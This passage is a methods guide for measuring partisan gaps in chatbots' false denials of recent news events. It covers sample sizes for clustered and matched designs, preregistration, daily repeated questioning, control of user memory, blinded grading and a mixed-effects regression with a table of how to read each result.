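(events × answers per event) ÷ [1 + (answers per event − 1) × ρ]

The correlation ρ measures how alike the answers about one event are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With a correlation of 0.6, ten answers on each of 100 events give as much information as 1,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 156, independent answers. Collecting more answers about the same 100 events could not raise that number above about 167.

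Researchers who treat related questions as independent can badly overstate their precision. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, re-examined a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. The standard error, which measures how far a score is likely to be off by chance, was three times as large once Miller accounted for the shared passages.

Different events can also overlap, for example when ten of them come from one government shutdown. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of this kind of overlap using maths problems built from templates. A model's score on 100 problems typically varied by 2.7 percentage points when each problem had its own template, and by 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. The correlation between problems from the same template was 0.74, compared with only about 0.04 between programming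 tasks from the same software project. Nobody knows where political news falls in that range, so the team should run a small pilot to estimate it, and limit how many events it takes from any one story.

### What pairing saves

Matched events reduce the numbers because two events in a set tend to be easy or hard together. Miller gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it also works for comparing two parties' events within matched sets:

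n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) ÷ δ²

- δ is the gap that the team wants to detect.
- ω² is how much the difference between the two events' underlying error rates varies from set to set. Better matching makes it smaller.
- σ₁² and σ₂² are the variation between repeated answers about the same event, for each party.
- K is the number of answers per event.

The table gives the number of events per party or per cell, which in the matched designs is also the number of sets. The figures assume a correlation of 0.6 between answers about the same event and 0.5 between the underlying error rates of matched events.

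| Design | 20% against 25% | 20% against 30% | 10-point excess in one of four cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched, one answer each | 1,090 | 290 | 540 |
| Unmatched, five answers each | 740 | 200 | 370 |
| Matched, one answer each | 765 | 205 | 380 |
| Matched, five answers each | 415 | 110 | 205 |

Matching and five answers together cut the requirement by more than half. But the 0.5 is a guess about how well the matching will work. If matched events turn out to be unrelated in difficulty, the requirement in the second row applies instead.

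Comparisons that reuse the same events need much less data. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that pairing and averaging can reduce the smallest detectable difference between two models on a programming test from 11 percentage points to between two and four. Comparing answers with search on and search off could bring as large an improvement, because both conditions use the same events. Comparing parties brings a smaller improvement, since a Republican's resignation and a Democrat's always differ in something besides party.

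These formulas are approximations. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for asking a model the same question many times, recommends simulation instead. The team would generate artificial answers with a known gap, run its planned analysis on them a thousand times, and count how often the analysis found the gap.

### When there are too few events

The team may not find 415 good sets for a model whose cutoff was six months ago. With 100 sets and five answers each, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 10 points or more. The team can still run the study, provided it states this limit beforehand and doesn't treat a smaller observed gap as proof that the model is even-handed.

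A team can gather more events by waiting if it uses an open-weight model, because anyone can keep running the same version while the number of events after its cutoff grows every month. The team should decide in advance when to stop adding events, because checking the result each month and stopping at the first significant gap makes a false positive much more likely. State politics can also supply more events.

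Loosening the matching would be a mistake, because it replaces uncertainty with a confound. Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. If six chatbots deny the same obscure resignation, the event was probably difficult for all of them, and the team still has evidence from only one event.

Small studies also need different statistics. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the standard formulas usually give error bars that are much too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. They recommend alternatives, including Bayesian methods, and provide software for them.

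### Registering the plan

The team should publish a date-stamped plan before collecting any answers. It should name one main comparison, such as the party gap on true political events after the cutoff, with search off and without saying who is asking. Otherwise, with seven factors, the team could search through dozens of comparisons until one looked significant. It could also try different models and prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites research in which someone choosing these settings dishonestly could have reversed the direction of 68% of significant results.

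The plan also has to state the smallest gap that matters. If the team chooses five percentage points, and the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −5 and +5, it can report that any difference is too small to matter. When the true gap is zero, about 415 matched sets give an 80% chance of reaching that result. Detecting a gap between rates of 20% and 25% takes the same number.

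Registration is weaker protection for research on chatbots than for a medical trial, because a researcher can privately try out analyses on an existing model before registering one. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the analysis and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested this on tasks with no real effect to find, such as looking for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020. In about 73% of cases, settings that produced a false finding on one model did not produce one on the next.

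That would catch most, but not all, manipulation. It also can't explain an error by a model already in use, such as the version of ChatGPT that denied Kirk's death. The team could run the same plan on both that model and the new one, and treat only the new model's results as confirmation.

The team should test its own method too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples of answers from the same model, where there is no true difference to find. The earlier method it adapts also used cases with a known effect. In a study of party bias, the team could shuffle the party labels and check that the gap between parties disappears. It could then instruct a model to doubt news that helps one party and check that the analysis detects the slant. If the analysis misses it, a finding of no bias in an ordinary chatbot is weak evidence that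 the chatbot is unbiased.

### Asking the questions, day after day

The best example of repeated questioning is an MIT study, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 573 questions and asked each one in 22 versions, some of which began with a statement such as "I am a Democrat". They put most of them to 12 model set-ups nearly every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. Eight were models without search, one was Perplexity's model with its own search, and three were models from the first eight with Google search added. Once a week the researchers also asked 32 questions on maths, medicine and general knowledge, to detect changes unrelated to the election.

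The study mainly measured how much the content of the answers changed, and didn't compare factual errors by party. Some of the changes were hard to explain. On 3 September, several OpenAI and Anthropic models without search began answering differently. Before that date, a typical answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the popular vote said that Kamala Harris was not the Democratic nominee. Afterwards, a typical answer said that neither Harris nor Trump was a confirmed nominee. Someone who asked only once could have recorded an error about Democrats or doubts about both parties, depending on the day.

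Cen and colleagues had requested a fixed version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its results still shifted, so recording a version name doesn't guarantee that nothing has changed. The Perplexity model in the study changed on the same date, which may be a coincidence. When two companies' models shift on the same day, the testers' own software could also be the cause.

To save money, the researchers also cut off every answer after 128 tokens (words or word fragments), and many answers from models with search ended before they reached the point. In a study of false denials, such a limit could make search look less helpful than it is.

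The full project cost $33,482, plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google, or about 0.3 cents for each of the 16 million answers reported in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025). Current models with search may cost more, but finding matched events and paying people to grade answers would probably still be the largest expenses. The answers came from only 573 questions, so they would be far less informative about party differences than one might expect from so many answers.

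The MIT team left out consumer apps such as ChatGPT because of question limits and because the apps personalised answers using past chats. Smaller studies can include them. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) questioned five chatbot set-ups through their ordinary apps twice a day for 30 days, using a fresh temporary chat each time. The study tested judgments of policies rather than facts, but it revealed three changes in the services that left little or no trace on the screen.

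One of those changes would seriously disrupt a test of false denials. Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave its training cutoff as January 2026, but on six days it gave August 2026, and its answers changed on exactly those days. An event from April 2026 could have moved from after the cutoff to before it and back within a week. The team should measure the cutoff at the start and also ask a few dated factual questions every day.

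For every answer, the team should record:

- the date, time and model version
- the system prompt (the company's standing instructions), where it is visible, and all settings
- the search queries, the pages returned and the pages cited
- the complete answer, including any refusal.

The team should ask all the questions in a set within the same hour and in random order, so that a hidden update affects both parties' events alike. It should also leave the randomness setting, known as temperature, at its normal value. Lowering the temperature makes repeated answers more alike, but Miller shows that it can also replace variation that averaging those answers would remove with variation that averaging can't remove. The team would also be testing a different set-up from the one people use.

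### Controlling what the chatbot knows about the user

A chatbot can learn a user's politics from a sentence such as "I am a Republican", but many products also store notes about users from earlier conversations. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, tested such notes on six models with questions about the 2026 midterm elections, keeping the search results fixed. Notes saying that the user was a Republican, or distrusted mainstream media, shifted the models' citations to the right. The note about distrust also raised citations of sources containing misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 percentage points.

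This experiment measured citations rather than wrong answers, but it shows how who is asking could affect a model's answers through the sources it uses, even when the search engine returns the same pages. The team should use new accounts with memory switched off for the main comparison, and can then add memories as a separate condition.

Hagar's software, TRACE, allows this kind of control. It runs a model inside an openly documented set-up, changes one component at a time, and records everything sent to the model. The team could use it to give a model equally clear pages about both parties' events. But a commercial chatbot gives its model different instructions and tools, so the team would still have to test the chatbot itself.

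### Grading the answers

The main comparison involves two true political events in each of the 415 sets and five answers about each event. That makes 4,150 answers, few enough for people to grade them all. One Republican and one Democrat should score each answer as confirming the event, denying it, expressing uncertainty or refusing to answer, and a third person should settle disagreements.

The graders shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or what the asker had said about their politics. The team can hide which party an event involves by replacing names with labels such as "the mayor", although some events will remain recognisable. It should publish how often the graders agreed, with separate figures for each party's events.

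An AI grader could score the remaining answers after the team has checked it against the human scores. More than one grader would be better. In a test of safety ratings, Messing found that differences between three AI graders accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average score, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Whether an answer says that a mayor resigned is easier to judge than whether it is safe, so differences between graders should matter less here.

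### The regression

A regression estimates the effect of each factor while taking the others into account. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends a generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression, for this kind of data. Its *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population the questions represent. A party study needs to estimate accuracy on the wider population, because the aim is to learn about political news in general, not just the events in the sample.

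In words, the chance that a chatbot rejects a claim depends on the party it helps, whether it is true, whether it is political, how long after the cutoff the event happened, and what evidence the chatbot had. Each event and each matched set also has its own level of difficulty. In symbols:

log-odds(Y = 1) = α + βR + θRT + ηRN + γX + f(m) + u + v + w

- Y is 1 if the answer rejects the claim and 0 if it accepts it. The team analyses refusals and "unsure" answers separately.
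- α is the starting level.
- R is +½ for claims that help Republicans and −½ for claims that help Democrats. A nonpolitical claim takes the value of its political partner.
- T is +½ for true claims and −½ for false ones.
- N is 1 for nonpolitical claims and 0 for political ones.
- X stands for the remaining factors and combinations, including those of party with search and with the stated asker, and γ for their effects.
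- f(m) is a flexible curve for the number of months between the event and the measured cutoff.
- u, v and w are random differences between matched sets, events and wordings.

The most important term is β, which measures how much more readily the chatbot rejects claims that help Republicans than claims that help Democrats. It averages over true and false claims, with search off and no stated asker. A positive θ means the chatbot is worse at telling true claims from false ones when they help Republicans, which suggests less knowledge rather than a stricter standard. The main comparison, the gap on true claims alone, is β + θ/2.

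The nonpolitical partners test whether the matching worked. Their gap, β + η, should be close to zero. If it is as large as the political gap, the Republican half of the sample was probably just harder.

The term v makes the event the unit of sampling. Without it, the regression would treat 45 answers about one resignation as if they were about 45 different resignations. If several sets come from one continuing story, the team should add a similar term for the story.

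Log-odds are hard to interpret, so the team should convert the results into percentage points. A log-odds difference of 0.29, for example, raises a 20% rejection rate to 25%. As a check, the team can average the answers about each event, subtract one party's average from the other's within each set, and see whether the mean difference is similar. The software library *evalci* (2026) can do these paired and clustered calculations.

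### What each result would show

The table applies only if the matching is sound and the graders agree well enough. Except in the rows about confidence intervals, the differences must also be too large to attribute to chance.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The chatbot denies political and nonpolitical events equally often after the cutoff, for both parties, and search corrects most errors. | Outdated knowledge and missing searches explain most of the denials. |
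| It denies more political events than nonpolitical ones, but equally for both parties. | Something about political subjects causes errors, such as caution in training. There is no sign of partisan bias. |
| It makes more errors on one party's claims, both by rejecting true ones and by accepting false ones. | It knows less about that party's news. The cause may be uneven coverage. |
| It rejects one party's true and false claims more readily, even with the article supplied. | It applies a stricter standard to that party's claims. This is partisan bias. |
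| It does the same with search off, but not with the article supplied. | It fills gaps in its knowledge in a partisan way, but accepts clear evidence. |
| The gap appears only with search on. | The cause lies in searching or sources. Only the search records can show where. |
| The gap appears only when the asker states a party, and reverses with the asker's party. | This is an asker effect, not a fixed slant. |
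| The nonpolitical partners show the same gap. | Cannot tell. The matching has probably failed. |
| The confidence interval lies entirely within the smallest gap that matters. | Any party difference is too small to matter, for this version and period. |
| The interval includes both zero and a gap that matters. | Cannot tell. The study needs more events. |
| Republican and Democratic graders reach different results. | Cannot tell until the team resolves the disagreement. |

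A real study could find several of these results at once. An old cutoff might cause a chatbot to deny 35 of every 100 events for each party, and a partisan standard might add five more denials for one of them. The team should then report both numbers instead of choosing a single cause.

A safety rule or a pattern in the training text could produce partisan bias, so even the clearest finding of bias wouldn't show that the model's political opinions caused it. To test whether they did, researchers would have to change the model's political lean and repeat the study. The finding also wouldn't show that anyone at the company intended the bias.

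### What outsiders can't do without company logs

An outside team can see that an answer has no citations, but often can't tell whether the chatbot never searched, searched and found nothing, or found pages and ignored them. It can't see whether a filter had flagged the question as a likely hoax. It usually can't confirm which version of the model answered, or whether the company was testing a change on some of its users that day. These gaps matter most when a difference between parties appears only when search is on.

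Outsiders also can't measure how often false denials reach the public. Their test questions come from a news index, while real users choose their own topics and wording, and some have years of stored conversations. Donated conversations can help, but the people who donate them may not be typical users.

A company could fill many of these gaps without revealing anyone's private chats. It could run the team's matched claims through its own product and release the internal records of those runs, including whether the product searched and every page it retrieved. It could also publish how often its system searched for each party's events.

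A new test wouldn't settle why ChatGPT denied Kirk's death in December 2025, because the product has changed since then. OpenAI's records of those conversations, if it still has them, could show whether a search ran. Without them, the cause of those answers may never be known for certain.
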